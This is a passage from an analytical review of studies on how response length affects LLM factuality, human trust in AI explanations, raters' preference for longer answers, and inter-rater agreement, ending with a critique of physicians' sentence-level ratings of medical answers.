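Short and long answers are also hard to compare because the answers themselves change. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to write about 183 people and 140 other subjects, such as viruses and musical concepts. They varied only the requested length, from 100 to 500 words in steps of 100. An automatic checker split each response into single facts, compared them with a Wikipedia page, and ran a web search for any fact the page didn't support.

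Factual precision, the share of facts that are supported, fell from 94.5% in 100-word biographies to 92.2% at 200 words and 90.5% at 500. For the other subjects, it fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500. If a 500-word biography makes five times as many claims as a 100-word one, it contains nearly nine times as many unsupported claims.

Three people labelled 786 facts from biographies, and the checker matched their majority verdict on 89% of them, so its error rate is larger than the drop it detected. A constant error rate wouldn't create a trend, but obscure facts are harder to find in a web search, so the checker may have rejected more true facts in the longer responses, which would exaggerate the decline. The annotators also disagreed with each other on some facts, even when judging one at a time (Fleiss' kappa was 0.77). In a sample of 50 disagreements, only 24% came from annotator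 mistakes. Most of the rest were matters of interpretation, such as whether Ramesses III "established the stability of Egypt".

Zhao and colleagues tested three explanations for the falling precision:

- **Errors lead to more errors.** They put a mistake into the first sentence of each biography and had the model continue. Precision in the remaining sentences was 91.2%, compared with 90.8% after the original sentence.
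- **The model loses accuracy as the text before a passage grows.** They asked for a 200-word section on a person's career after an "early life" section of varying length. Precision in the career section stayed at about 92% whether the earlier section had 100 words or 400.
- **The model runs out of facts it knows well.** They compared 400 words on a single topic with 200 words on each of two topics. Precision was 2.3 to 2.9 points higher with two topics.

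Only the last explanation held up. If a model starts with what it knows best, the claims it adds to fill a longer answer are likely to be more obscure, and so harder for a person to check. So a rater who misses more errors in long answers may be reading just as carefully as in short ones. The result comes from one model, and newer systems that search the web while writing may not run out of facts in the same way.

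Longer answers can also have a lower error rate. In the data from Valjakka and colleagues, most TruthfulQA answers hit the length limit and most HotpotQA answers didn't, but the first annotator found hallucinations in 31% of the TruthfulQA answers and 72% of the HotpotQA answers. Kappa and raw agreement both shift with the error rate, so isolating the effect of length on raters requires an experiment that keeps the errors the same and changes only the amount of text around them.

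## Readers checking AI explanations of different lengths

Longer explanations tend to make readers more confident in an AI's answer without making them much better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Most experiments supporting this changed only the text around the answer. One small experiment found that readers caught the most errors in explanations of medium length, but that finding depends on seven faulty items.

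### Errors planted in the conclusion

In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 professionals from fields such as finance, healthcare and public administration to judge whether GPT-5's answers to 15 reasoning questions were correct. They adapted the questions from the Watson-Glaser test, which employers use to assess critical thinking. One question asked whether a short statement about free speech and democracy depended on a particular assumption. Each answer contained a step-by-step analysis and a yes-or-no conclusion, in 42 to 150 words.

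Eight responses were correct. In the other seven, the researchers planted an error in the conclusion and left the reasoning before it intact. They sorted the responses by word count into a short, a medium and a long third. The table shows how often readers judged correctly, as estimated by the researchers' statistical model, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The last row averages the two rates above it:

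| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected a wrong response | 24.5% (12.7–42.2) | 54.2% (36.2–71.3) | 30.7% (16.9–49.1) |
| Accepted a correct response | 71.5% (53.3–84.7) | 81.1% (72.2–87.6) | 79.5% (54.2–92.7) |
| Balanced accuracy | 48% | 68% | 55% |

Readers accepted most responses, including 75.5% of the short wrong ones and 71.5% of the short correct ones, so their judgments of short responses were about as accurate as chance. Friedman and colleagues suggest that medium length may be a "sweet spot", with enough reasoning to engage readers without overwhelming them.

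### Does medium length really help?

The researchers predicted the medium-length advantage, which makes it more credible. But there were only seven faulty responses across three groups, or two or three per group, and each response appeared at only one length. Comparing medium with short therefore also means comparing different questions, and a single easy item could produce the whole effect. For example, if the medium group had two faulty responses, and readers caught one 28% of the time, much as in the other groups, and the other 80% of the time because its contradiction happened to be obvious, the average would be 54%.

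The statistical model gave each question its own baseline difficulty, but when a question appears at only one length, the data can't separate its difficulty from the effect of its length. The model had no equivalent term for differences between people, so the intervals are probably somewhat too narrow.

Even as published, the intervals for wrong responses overlap. A rough calculation from them gives p-values of about 0.02 for medium against short and 0.07 for medium against long, before correcting for comparing three groups. Medium length may have a real advantage, but the evidence is suggestive at best and doesn't justify designing products around it.

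The researchers always put the errors in the conclusion, so longer responses didn't have more places where an error could appear. Readers only had to notice that the conclusion contradicted the rest, and some did. One wrote that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end". Very short responses may contain too little reasoning for readers to notice the contradiction, which could explain why readers did badly on them, but not why they also did badly on long ones. Accuracy might change differently with length if the errors were in the middle of the reasoning.

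### The calibration gap and the discrimination gap

A better design is to show the same answer to different people at different lengths. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) did this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, published in final form in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025. Across two experiments, 301 people each saw 40 questions with an AI's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. The researchers chose many questions on which the models were unsure, so only 50% to 63% of the answers were right.

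They also recorded each model's own confidence, meaning the probability that it assigned internally to its answer. Readers never saw this number. Here is an invented example with four answers:

| Answer | Truth | Model's confidence | Reader's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 80% | 90% |
| 2 | right | 60% | 70% |
| 3 | wrong | 40% | 85% |
| 4 | wrong | 20% | 75% |

Half the answers are right. The model's average confidence is 50%, which matches, while the reader's is 80%, which is 30 points too high. The calibration gap is the difference between the reader's error and the model's, so here it is 30 points.

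The discrimination gap measures how much better the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones than the reader's does. Each is scored by AUC (area under the curve), the share of right-wrong answer pairs in which confidence is higher for the right answer. Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives four pairs. The model is more confident in the right answer in all four, so its score is 1. The reader is more confident in the right answer in only two, so the reader's score is 0.5, the same as guessing. The discrimination gap is the difference, 0.5.

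If the reader in the example became more sceptical and took 30 points off every estimate, the calibration gap would disappear, but the other gap would remain because the reader still couldn't tell which answers were wrong.

With real data, Steyvers and colleagues first grouped answers by confidence, so that overconfidence about some answers couldn't cancel underconfidence about others:

calibration error = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |average confidence in the group − accuracy in the group|

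In the first experiment, 122 people read the explanations that the models wrote by default:

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, model | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Calibration error, readers | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Discrimination, model | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Discrimination, readers | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

The calibration gap was small for the trivia questions, but the discrimination gap was large in all three cases. Readers were only slightly better than chance at recognising which answers were right, because the default explanations didn't convey how unsure the model was. On the multiple-choice questions, people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic weren't significantly better at this than other readers. When readers had to answer those questions themselves, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time across both experiments. When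 they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model's answers to the same questions.

### What extra words did to confidence

In the second experiment, the researchers had the model write nine versions of its response for each answer, one for each combination of three lengths and three levels of expressed certainty ("I am sure", "somewhat sure" and "not sure"). The shortest versions stated only the answer and the certainty, and had a median length of nine words. The short explanations had medians of 24 to 34 words, depending on the model, and the long ones had medians of 64 to 115. Each of the 179 participants saw only one version of the response to any question.

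Readers were more confident with a short explanation than with none (Bayes factor above 100), and more confident still with a long one (Bayes factor of 25 for long against short). A Bayes factor of 25 means that the data are 25 times as likely if there is a difference as if there is none. Discrimination didn't improve, averaging 0.57 with no explanation and 0.54 with a long one, and the data favoured "no difference" by about four to one.

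The result for confidence is more secure than the result for discrimination. The researchers assigned the three degrees of certainty without regard to whether the answers were right, so "I am sure" was no more likely to accompany a right answer than a wrong one. Readers relied on these phrases, which pushed their discrimination towards 0.5 at every length and made any benefit of longer explanations harder to detect.

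The prompts also changed the content of the explanations as well as their length. In one published example, GPT-3.5's long "not sure" explanation concluded that its answer was most likely right, while the short one ended by naming a different option as correct. Some of readers' extra confidence in long explanations may therefore come from what those explanations argued.

Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a system whose stated certainty matched the model's actual confidence, by keeping only the ratings where the two matched. Readers' discrimination was 0.65 to 0.69, compared with 0.59 to 0.60 for default explanations. A few words about the model's confidence improved discrimination more than a hundred words of argument did. But they didn't make readers' own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate, since knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't reveal the right one.

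### Confidence in wrong answers

The average confidence in these experiments combines right and wrong answers. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports confidence separately for each. In its preregistered experiment, 308 people each answered eight difficult two-option factual questions with help from an AI called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Some of Theta's responses were a single sentence, while others added an explanation, up to 180 words in total.

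When Theta was wrong and gave no sources, adding an explanation raised people's confidence from 4.92 to 5.47 on a 7-point scale. Their accuracy fell from 21.8% to 17.2%, though this drop could be due to chance. When Theta was right, confidence also rose, and accuracy increased from 67.2% to 78.2%. The average of the two accuracy rates rose slightly, from 44.5% to 47.7%. Explanations mostly made people agree with Theta more often, which helped when it was right.

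Links to sources raised accuracy on Theta's wrong answers from 21.8% to 31.8%, but only to 23.1% when an explanation accompanied the links. Kim and colleagues found that people relied on wrong answers less when the explanation contained an obvious contradiction than when there was no explanation. In one case Theta wrote that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, then gave the figures as 213 million out of 430 million, which is about half. Kim and colleagues caution that such contradictions may be harder to notice in long or technical text.

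Two smaller experiments also found that confidence rose more than accuracy. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how a model would answer follow-up questions. With explanations, their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people saw the AI's answer first and its explanation afterwards. Their confidence increased during the task, but their accuracy was 49.8% before the explanation and 48.8% after.

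None of these experiments tests long text. *Effects of AI Explanation Length on User Trust and Acceptance* (Maehigashi and Yamada) used a wider range, from 50 to 1,000 Japanese characters (the longest would be roughly 400 to 500 words in English). People chose between routes with an AI's advice, and accepted it more often when the explanation was 300 or 1,000 characters long than when it was 50. The difference between 100 and 300 characters wasn't significant, so the effect may level off early. Since the choice of route was a preference, the experiment can't show whether the extra acceptance was a mistake.

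Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, included a full reasoning trace, the working that a model writes out before it answers, and a summary of the same trace. About 25 high school graduates in each of five groups judged answers to hard science and maths problems, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment:

| What readers saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Rated the text helpful |
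|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | – |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, readers who saw the full reasoning trace accepted more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and about as many wrong ones. These figures don't support the study's conclusion that traces make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. The content of the text seems to have mattered at least as much as its length, because readers accepted the fewest wrong answers when they saw arguments on both sides and the most when they saw only arguments in favour. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so each percentage has a margin of error of about 10 points, and even the 11-point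 difference between these two groups could be chance.

### When the readers are language models

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments on AI-written explanations of up to 200 words, but all 2,730 judgments came from two LLM judges, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. The judges assessed forecasts of a household's electricity use. Explanations didn't clearly improve accuracy in any experiment.

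When the judges were wrong about the size of a forecast's error, their average confidence was 3.46 out of 5 with only the basic data and 3.90 with an explanation. That comparison overstates the explanation's effect, because the explanation came with the forecasting model's track record and figures for how much each input had affected the forecast. Across all judgments, adding an explanation to this other information raised confidence only from 3.81 to 3.92, which wasn't statistically significant.

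Another experiment replaced some explanations with ones written for a different week. Confidence was 3.81 with no explanation, 3.90 with a mismatched one and 3.95 with the real one. The mismatched text seems to have been nearly as reassuring as the real text, although its effect was borderline significant.

Explanations did the clearest harm when the researchers corrupted the forecasting model's inputs and asked the judges whether each forecast was reliable. The judges caught 30% of the unreliable forecasts when they saw no explanation and 15% when they saw one. Whether people would react the same way is unknown.

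### Why accuracy says little about agreement

All these experiments measure the average accuracy of individual readers. None reports how often two readers gave the same verdict on the same explanation, which can't be calculated from average accuracy.

Suppose a share p of readers judge a text correctly, and they judge independently. Two readers agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

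If the wrong responses within each of Friedman and colleagues' length groups were equally hard to judge, two readers would agree 63% of the time on short ones, 50% on medium ones and 57% on long ones. Agreement would be lowest at medium length, even though accuracy was highest there, because most readers of the short and long responses made the same mistake.

The same formula, applied to the experiment by Kim and colleagues, also shows that agreement can be misleading. Adding an explanation without sources would raise agreement from 56% to 66% when Theta was right, and from 66% to 72% when it was wrong. Someone who saw only these figures would conclude that explanations improved the ratings in both cases. Kappa would treat nearly all of this agreement as chance, since it comes from readers saying "correct" most of the time.

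These figures are illustrations, because real questions differ in difficulty. For example, if every reader catches one error and no reader catches another, accuracy is 50% and agreement is 100%. If half the readers catch each error, accuracy is still 50%, but agreement is about 50%.

Steyvers and colleagues measured agreement between people on styles of answer, not on individual answers. In each version of the second experiment, about 60 people rated 40 answers each. This gave roughly 2,400 ratings for more than 3,000 combinations of question, length and certainty, so two people rarely saw the same text. The researchers averaged each person's confidence for each of the nine styles and correlated these averages between people. The mean correlations were 0.55 for GPT-3.5, 0.55 for PaLM 2 and 0.34 for GPT-4o mini.

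These correlations show that readers tended to respond to length and expressed certainty in the same way. The researchers had assigned both of these surface cues without regard to whether the answer was right. Readers partly agreed about which styles to trust, but the correlations don't show whether they would agree about a particular answer, or whether they would agree less about a long explanation than a short one. All 24 people judged the same 15 responses, so Friedman and colleagues' data could show how often readers agreed about particular answers, but the published results contain no agreement statistic.

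## Length against correctness when raters compare answers

People choosing between two answers tend to prefer the longer one. Crowd workers have preferred it even when it contained serious errors and the shorter one didn't. Better-qualified raters also like longer answers but penalise errors much more than crowd workers do. These results concern differences in length between two answers. There is much less evidence on whether raters agree less when both answers are long.

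### Planted errors in short and long answers

In an early experiment, *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) varied length and correctness separately. OpenAI's GPT-4 answered 40 general questions in six ways: correctly, with one minor factual error, with about three minor errors, with about three major errors, with spelling mistakes, and with grammatical ones. Each kind of answer had a long version of about 100 words and a short one of about 50, which made 12 types. Wu and Aji checked every answer by hand and edited any that lacked the intended errors.

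The minor errors were mostly invented names and wrong numbers. Some major ones were absurd, such as an answer about coping with stress that recommended 10 cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

On Amazon Mechanical Turk, 377 crowd workers made 5,280 comparisons, covering every pair of answer types on every question in both orders. They picked the better answer or declared a tie. A group of 20 experts judged 200 of the same pairs. The experts needed at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, but didn't have to specialize in the topic.

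The researchers converted these choices into Elo ratings, the system that chess uses to rank players. Each answer type starts at 1,000 points. When type A meets type B,

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

A win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. After each comparison,

new rating of A = old rating + 32 × (actual score − expected score)

If two types have equal ratings, the winner gains 16 points and the loser drops 16. A lead of 100 points implies an expected score of 0.64. These are the ratings for overall preference:

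| | Crowd workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Long, correct | 1,091 | 1,162 |
| Short, correct | 970 | 1,029 |
| Long, several major errors | 1,025 | 892 |
| Short, several major errors | 937 | 832 |

Crowd workers rated long answers with major errors 55 points above short correct ones, which implies an expected score of 0.58 for the flawed answer. Experts rated the short correct answers 137 points higher than the long flawed ones, an expected score of 0.69 for the correct answer.

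Experts also favored longer answers. Short correct answers scored 121 points lower than longer correct ones with crowd workers and 133 points lower with experts. The two groups differed much more over errors. Three major errors in a 100-word answer lowered its score by 66 points with crowd workers and 270 with experts.

Experts' Elo ratings favored longer answers more than crowd workers' did, although Wu and Aji describe experts as the group least biased toward length. Averaged over all six types of answer, the long version led by 154 points with experts and 93 with crowd workers. Each type appeared in only about 33 of the experts' comparisons, so a difference of a few dozen points could be chance. The 270-point penalty for major errors is too large to dismiss as chance.

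### Did raters miss the errors or forgive them?

A rater who prefers a longer, flawed answer may have missed the errors, or noticed them and decided the extra detail mattered more. To find out which, the researchers also had raters judge accuracy, helpfulness and language separately.

When judging accuracy alone, crowd workers rated short answers with several major errors 955 and short correct answers 963. That implies an expected score of 0.51 for the correct answer, which is close to chance. Experts rated the same two types 787 and 1,040. Both types were about 50 words long, so neither reading load nor a difference in length explains why the crowd workers barely distinguished them.

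Length also affected accuracy ratings when neither answer contained factual errors. A rater who considered only accuracy should usually have called the long and short correct answers a tie, but crowd workers put the long version 93 points ahead and experts put it 140 points ahead. This is better evidence of bias than the overall preferences are, because extra detail can make a correct answer more useful but not more correct.

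Some crowd workers may barely have read the answers. The website made them wait 20 seconds before submitting a choice, but reading two 100-word answers takes 50 seconds at a typical speed of about 240 words a minute. Kappa between crowd workers and experts on overall preference was only 0.08. As in the surface-cue model, averaging thousands of these noisy judgments would not remove any preference for length that the workers shared. Wu and Aji didn't report agreement separately for long and short pairs.

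### Where the preference for length weakens

In Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, crowd workers gave quality ratings from 1 to 5 to 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides written by four AI models and human writers. Ratings rose with length until the texts became repetitive, and then fell.

A separate group of crowd workers marked errors in the same texts. They marked factual errors more often in the short and long texts than in the medium-length ones. Long texts make more claims, so more of them should contain an error, but the higher rate for short texts is harder to explain.

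Raters who dislike an answer may mark it down on everything. Hosking and colleagues included some answers that a model had written for a different prompt. Raters correctly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked more factual errors in them, despite being told to judge facts regardless of the prompt. Raters disappointed by a short answer could likewise mark more factual errors in it.

Tone may also contribute. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers instructed the models to write in different styles and checked about 300 of the outputs themselves. The table shows how often each group found a factual error:

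| Style | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |

Cautious answers tended to be shorter, and the researchers found fewer errors in them, but crowd workers marked more. The high rate of marked errors in short texts may therefore partly reflect how unsure those texts sounded. The researchers checked only about 60 outputs per style, so the differences between the three error rates they found could be due to chance. But the crowd workers clearly missed most of the errors in the default and assertive styles, even though they had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google.

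This would have been hard to detect from the raters' agreement. In the first experiment, their agreement on factual errors was 0.64 on Gwet's AC1, which Hosking and colleagues call good.

Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) also found, in *PARIKSHA*, that the preference for longer answers weakened when the difference in length was very large. Native speakers of 10 Indian languages compared answers of up to 300 words from 30 models, with three people judging each pair. The longer answer won more often as the gap grew, up to 100 words. When the gap was 40 to 100 words, GPT-4 as a judge favoured the longer answer about 60% of the time, and people favoured it slightly more often. Beyond 100 words the preference declined, which Watts and colleagues suggest is because very long answers in these languages may have contained gibberish.

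These raters agreed fairly well (Fleiss' kappa of 0.54), so a preference for longer answers isn't confined to careless or inconsistent raters. However, the win rates don't account for quality, and a 60% win rate could be reasonable if the longer answer was better in many of these pairs.

### Clinicians choosing between medical answers

*Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger and more recent dataset, in which more than 700 clinicians from over 28 countries made 26,804 comparisons between medical answers from 13 models. The clinicians also scored answers from −2 to +2 on criteria such as accuracy and harmlessness (the absence of dangerous advice). The answers they preferred were longer on average than the ones they rejected.

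To test whether the preferred answers were also safer, the researchers took about 5,200 comparisons in which the same clinician had chosen between two answers and scored both:

| Score of the chosen answer | Higher than the rejected one | Equal | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |

Clinicians in Elhassan and colleagues' study rarely sacrificed safety for length, by their own assessment. When the harmlessness scores of two answers differed, they chose the safer answer 93% of the time. The researchers emphasise that the chosen answer was no safer in 46% of cases, but in nearly all of those the two answers had equal scores, so the clinician had to choose on some other basis.

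But their own assessment may be wrong. Someone who has just chosen an answer may score it generously, and a clinician who overlooks a dangerous dose will prefer the answer and call it harmless. The study had no planted errors or independent check that could reveal such mistakes.

It also does not isolate length. A statistical model that predicted choices from length, clarity and completeness fitted slightly better than one that used accuracy and harmlessness (0.588 against 0.551, on a scale where 0 means no better than guessing). The researchers call the first group "surface" features, but completeness is a real merit in a medical answer. A model with all the features reached only 0.731, so the two groups also overlap heavily.

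Another of the study's results might suggest that clinicians' preferences are less closely related to accuracy when answers are longer. Among shorter answers, the models that clinicians preferred also tended to have higher accuracy scores, with a correlation of 0.62. Among longer answers, the correlation was 0.01. With about a dozen models, this difference could be due to chance. The study also reports that 23% of shorter answers and 50% of longer ones failed on harmlessness, but no model in its model-by-model results failed more than 18% of the time. Until someone explains the discrepancy, these comparisons by length deserve little weight.

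### Agreement when both answers are long

The studies so far mostly concern which answer wins. Testing whether long pairs are harder to judge requires relating agreement to a pair's total length. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) does this for MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 pairs of AI answers. Four people judged each pair, two of them with a graduate degree in the relevant field. They either chose the better answer and said whether their preference was slight or clear, or declared a tie.

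The measure of consensus gives a clear preference a weight of 1, a slight preference 0.5 and a tie 0:

consensus = |total weight for answer A − total weight for answer B| / 4

Four clear preferences for the same answer give a score of 1, and two clear preferences on each side give 0. The score doesn't quite measure agreement in the usual sense, because four raters who all call a tie agree perfectly but score 0. Four slight preferences for A score 0.5, the same as three clear preferences for A and one for B.

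Kaufmann and colleagues correlated text length with annotation time and consensus separately for each annotator, then took the median. Annotation time rose with length (+0.47), while consensus barely fell (−0.07). The time included answering extra questions and writing justifications, as well as reading.

A correlation as small as −0.07 could reflect either a mild, steady decline in consensus as length grows or a sharp drop among only the longest pairs. If consensus fell steadily with length, its average would be about 0.2 standard deviations lower for the longest tenth of pairs than for the shortest tenth. If length instead had no effect on 95% of pairs but lowered consensus by a full standard deviation in the longest 5%, the correlation would be almost the same, about −0.08. Average consensus for each band of length would distinguish the two patterns, but the published analysis gives only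 the correlation.

The researchers also removed pairs in which either text exceeded 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words, so the result doesn't cover reports of several pages. The analysis doesn't separate a pair's total length from the difference in length between its two texts. Longer pairs probably tend to have larger differences in word count, which give all four raters the same visible cue. That could keep consensus up even if each rater checked less of the content.

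De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025, *Tracing How Annotators Think*) studied how people read pairs of chatbot responses. They blurred the text on screen so that participants had to move the mouse over words to reveal them. Three people judged each of the 1,000 pairs. The prompt and both responses together averaged 356 words, and agreement was low (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25).

Participants reread text in 54% of trials, usually in the response they eventually chose. Those who agreed with each other reread more often than those who disagreed. Participants who disagreed switched back and forth between the two responses more often and read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315.

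These associations don't show that rereading improves judgment or that switching harms it. Two nearly equal responses would make people hesitate, switch between them and disagree, however carefully they read. People may also be more likely to go back to a favourite before submitting when the choice is easy.

De Langis and colleagues found that people skipped more words toward the end of a response, especially in the one they rejected. Yet people who disagreed had read almost the same share of the words as people who agreed (57% and 58%). The reading traces fit the model in which raters run out of time and all miss the errors near the end, but they can't confirm it because the responses had no known errors. The researchers also left out the longest 10% of texts and didn't report how agreement varied with length.

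### When a preference for longer answers is justified

A longer answer often contains more of what the reader wanted. Wu and Aji found that both the experts and GPT-4 rated longer answers as more helpful, which they say is probably because those answers conveyed more information. Their criteria included the level of detail, so a rater who favoured the longer answer may simply have been following instructions. The drop in quality ratings once texts became repetitive also suggests that people were responding partly to content.

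Separating a justified preference from a bias requires pairs of answers in which only one thing changes. Suppose an original answer states five relevant facts in 100 words. Researchers could write a padded version with the same five facts in 200 words, an expanded version with ten facts in 200 words, and a flawed copy of the expanded version in which three of the facts are false. Three comparisons would then separate the explanations:

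| Comparison | What differs | What the choice reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Padded against original | Length | If raters prefer the padded version, they are biased toward length |
| Expanded against padded | Information | If raters prefer the expanded version, they value the extra facts |
| Expanded against flawed | Correctness | If raters have no preference, they are missing the errors or ignoring them |

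Repeating the same comparisons with answers of 1,000 and 2,000 words would show whether raters get worse at noticing errors as total length grows. At least two people would have to judge each pair to measure agreement as well as accuracy.

Wu and Aji's experiment covers part of this design. Its planted errors isolate correctness at a fixed length, but its long answers could contain more information as well as more words. The accuracy ratings of the two correct versions are therefore the closest the experiment comes to isolating bias.

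Where researchers can't write new answers, they can try to adjust for quality statistically:

log-odds that the longer answer wins = a × quality difference + b × length gap

The quality difference is the longer answer's quality minus the shorter one's. If b is still above zero after the adjustment, people seem to favour length for its own sake. However, any merit the quality measure misses will inflate b if longer answers tend to have more of it. The measure also has to come from someone other than the rater who made the choice, and the clinicians' scores did not.

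### What training on these ratings rewards

A reward model trained on people's choices can also learn their preference for length. In Wu and Aji's overall ratings from crowd workers, a correct answer scored 121 points higher at 100 words than at 50, while a 100-word answer scored 66 points higher with no errors than with three major ones. A reward model that reproduced these preferences exactly would reward the extra 50 words nearly twice as much as the absence of those errors. If it reproduced the experts' ratings instead, it would reward the extra words about half as much as the absence of errors.

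This calculation shows what the ratings would encourage, not what training has done to any model. Hosking and colleagues found some evidence of a similar effect on tone. More assertive answers received higher quality ratings (a correlation of 0.68), and Llama 2 13B, a Meta model trained with human feedback, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of rated quality. They call this evidence preliminary because the models differed in other ways too. Showing that training on ratings lengthens answers would require comparing the same model's answers to the same prompts before and after training.

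Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models to treat high agreement among raters as a sign of a strong preference. This raised the models' average score on RewardBench 2, a test of whether reward models identify better answers, from 52.6% to 55.6%, so agreement in MultiPref carried information about quality. But if raters agree because they all like longer answers, the same method would make the reward model favour length more strongly.

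If training makes answers longer, the next raters will have more to read. People in the mouse-tracking study already skipped the ends of responses that averaged less than 150 words.

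## Physicians rating clinical answers whole and by sentence

If raters skip the ends of long answers, they can be asked to judge one sentence at a time. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) recommended judging long summaries in small pieces because raters agreed more that way. *LONGQAEVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested this advice on medical answers. Physicians agreed more about correctness when they rated single sentences, but much less about relevance. The gain on correctness is doubtful, though, because nearly all the sentence ratings were favourable and physicians could have agreed about as often by chance.

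### Agreement depends on the quality being judged

The researchers took 100 questions from patients who used an online clinic. Every question came with an answer written by physicians, and GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B each wrote another, for a total of 300 answers. The physicians' answers averaged 106 tokens, GPT-4's 124 and Llama's 170, or roughly 80 to 130 words.

Six other physicians rated the answers, with three assigned to each. Every rater judged 150 answers both as a whole and by sentence. For the sentence ratings, they saw the full answer with one sentence highlighted and rated only that sentence, for up to six randomly chosen sentences per answer. The raters alternated between blocks of each format so that practice and fatigue wouldn't favour either one.

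The physicians judged whether the text was correct, was relevant to the question, and communicated risks. The last quality is called "safety" in the study, but an answer can be rated poorly on it just for leaving out side effects.

Bologna and colleagues reduced the ratings to three labels (agree, neutral and disagree) and measured agreement in two ways for the sentence format. They compared the labels for each sentence, and they also combined the sentences into a pass or fail for the whole answer. One incorrect sentence made an answer fail on correctness, while one good sentence was enough to pass on relevance or risk. These are the values of Randolph's kappa:

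| | Whole answer | Single sentences | Sentences combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Communicating risks | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.27 |

The researchers suggest that a rater can check a sentence's correctness against medical knowledge, while its relevance depends on several sentences together. One patient asked whether Accutane was like an antibiotic and whether it would affect a baby if she got pregnant. The physicians' answer included a sentence saying the drug treats severe acne. Raters might disagree about whether that sentence is useful background or irrelevant, even if they all think the whole answer addressed the question.

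Agreement about risks was low in both formats. Physicians were instructed to judge whether the text detailed "all potential consequences", and they can easily differ about how many warnings are enough.

### Time, confidence and consistency

Raters spent an average of 239 seconds rating a whole answer and 460 seconds rating the same answer sentence by sentence. They found the sentence format harder, but their confidence was almost the same (3.37 out of 5 for whole answers and 3.40 for sentences, p = 0.54). The extra time may also explain the higher agreement on correctness, since the study had no condition in which raters spent that long on a whole answer.

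To save time, Bologna and colleagues recommend rating only three sentences per answer. Scores from three sentences correlated above 0.8 with scores from all six. But the three sentences are part of the six, so the correlation would be about √(3/6) = 0.71 even if the ratings of different sentences were unrelated, assuming they were equally variable. And if one sentence out of six is wrong, a random sample of three will miss it half the time.

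Each rater also rated six answers again at the end of the study. On correctness, they gave the same label 97.2% of the time for whole answers and 86.4% for sentences. Consistency on relevance was also lower for sentences (63.9%, against 86.1% for whole answers), but consistency on risks was higher (66.7%, against 47.2%). With only six answers per rater, these differences could be due to chance, but they don't support the idea that rating by sentence makes a physician's judgments of correctness more stable.

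### How much agreement would chance produce?

Bologna and colleagues chose Randolph's kappa, which does not account for how common each label is, because they consider it better at capturing agreement among experts. They cite Singhal, Tu and colleagues (2023), who preferred it in *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* because some of the faults their physicians looked for were rare, which exposes other measures to the prevalence effect. But raters who call nearly everything correct will score highly on Randolph's kappa whether or not they notice the same errors.

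A rough calculation, which is not in the study, shows how much this could matter. The average correctness ratings by sentence were 0.98 for GPT-4, 0.93 for Llama and 0.99 for the physicians. Suppose these averages are the share of verdicts that were "correct", or about 97% overall. Two raters who independently labelled answers at random at that rate would agree with probability

0.967² + 0.033² ≈ 0.94

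With two labels, a Randolph's kappa of 0.88 means that raters agreed on 0.88 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 94% of answers. That is the same figure, to the nearest percentage point. The table extends the calculation to whole answers and to relevance, assuming that the less favourable whole-answer ratings were half "neutral" and half "disagree". The last row is kappa with chance agreement based on how common each label was:

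| | Correctness, whole | Correctness, sentences combined | Relevance, whole | Relevance, sentences combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable ratings | 88% | 97% | 85% | 72% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 78% | 94% | 73% | 60% |
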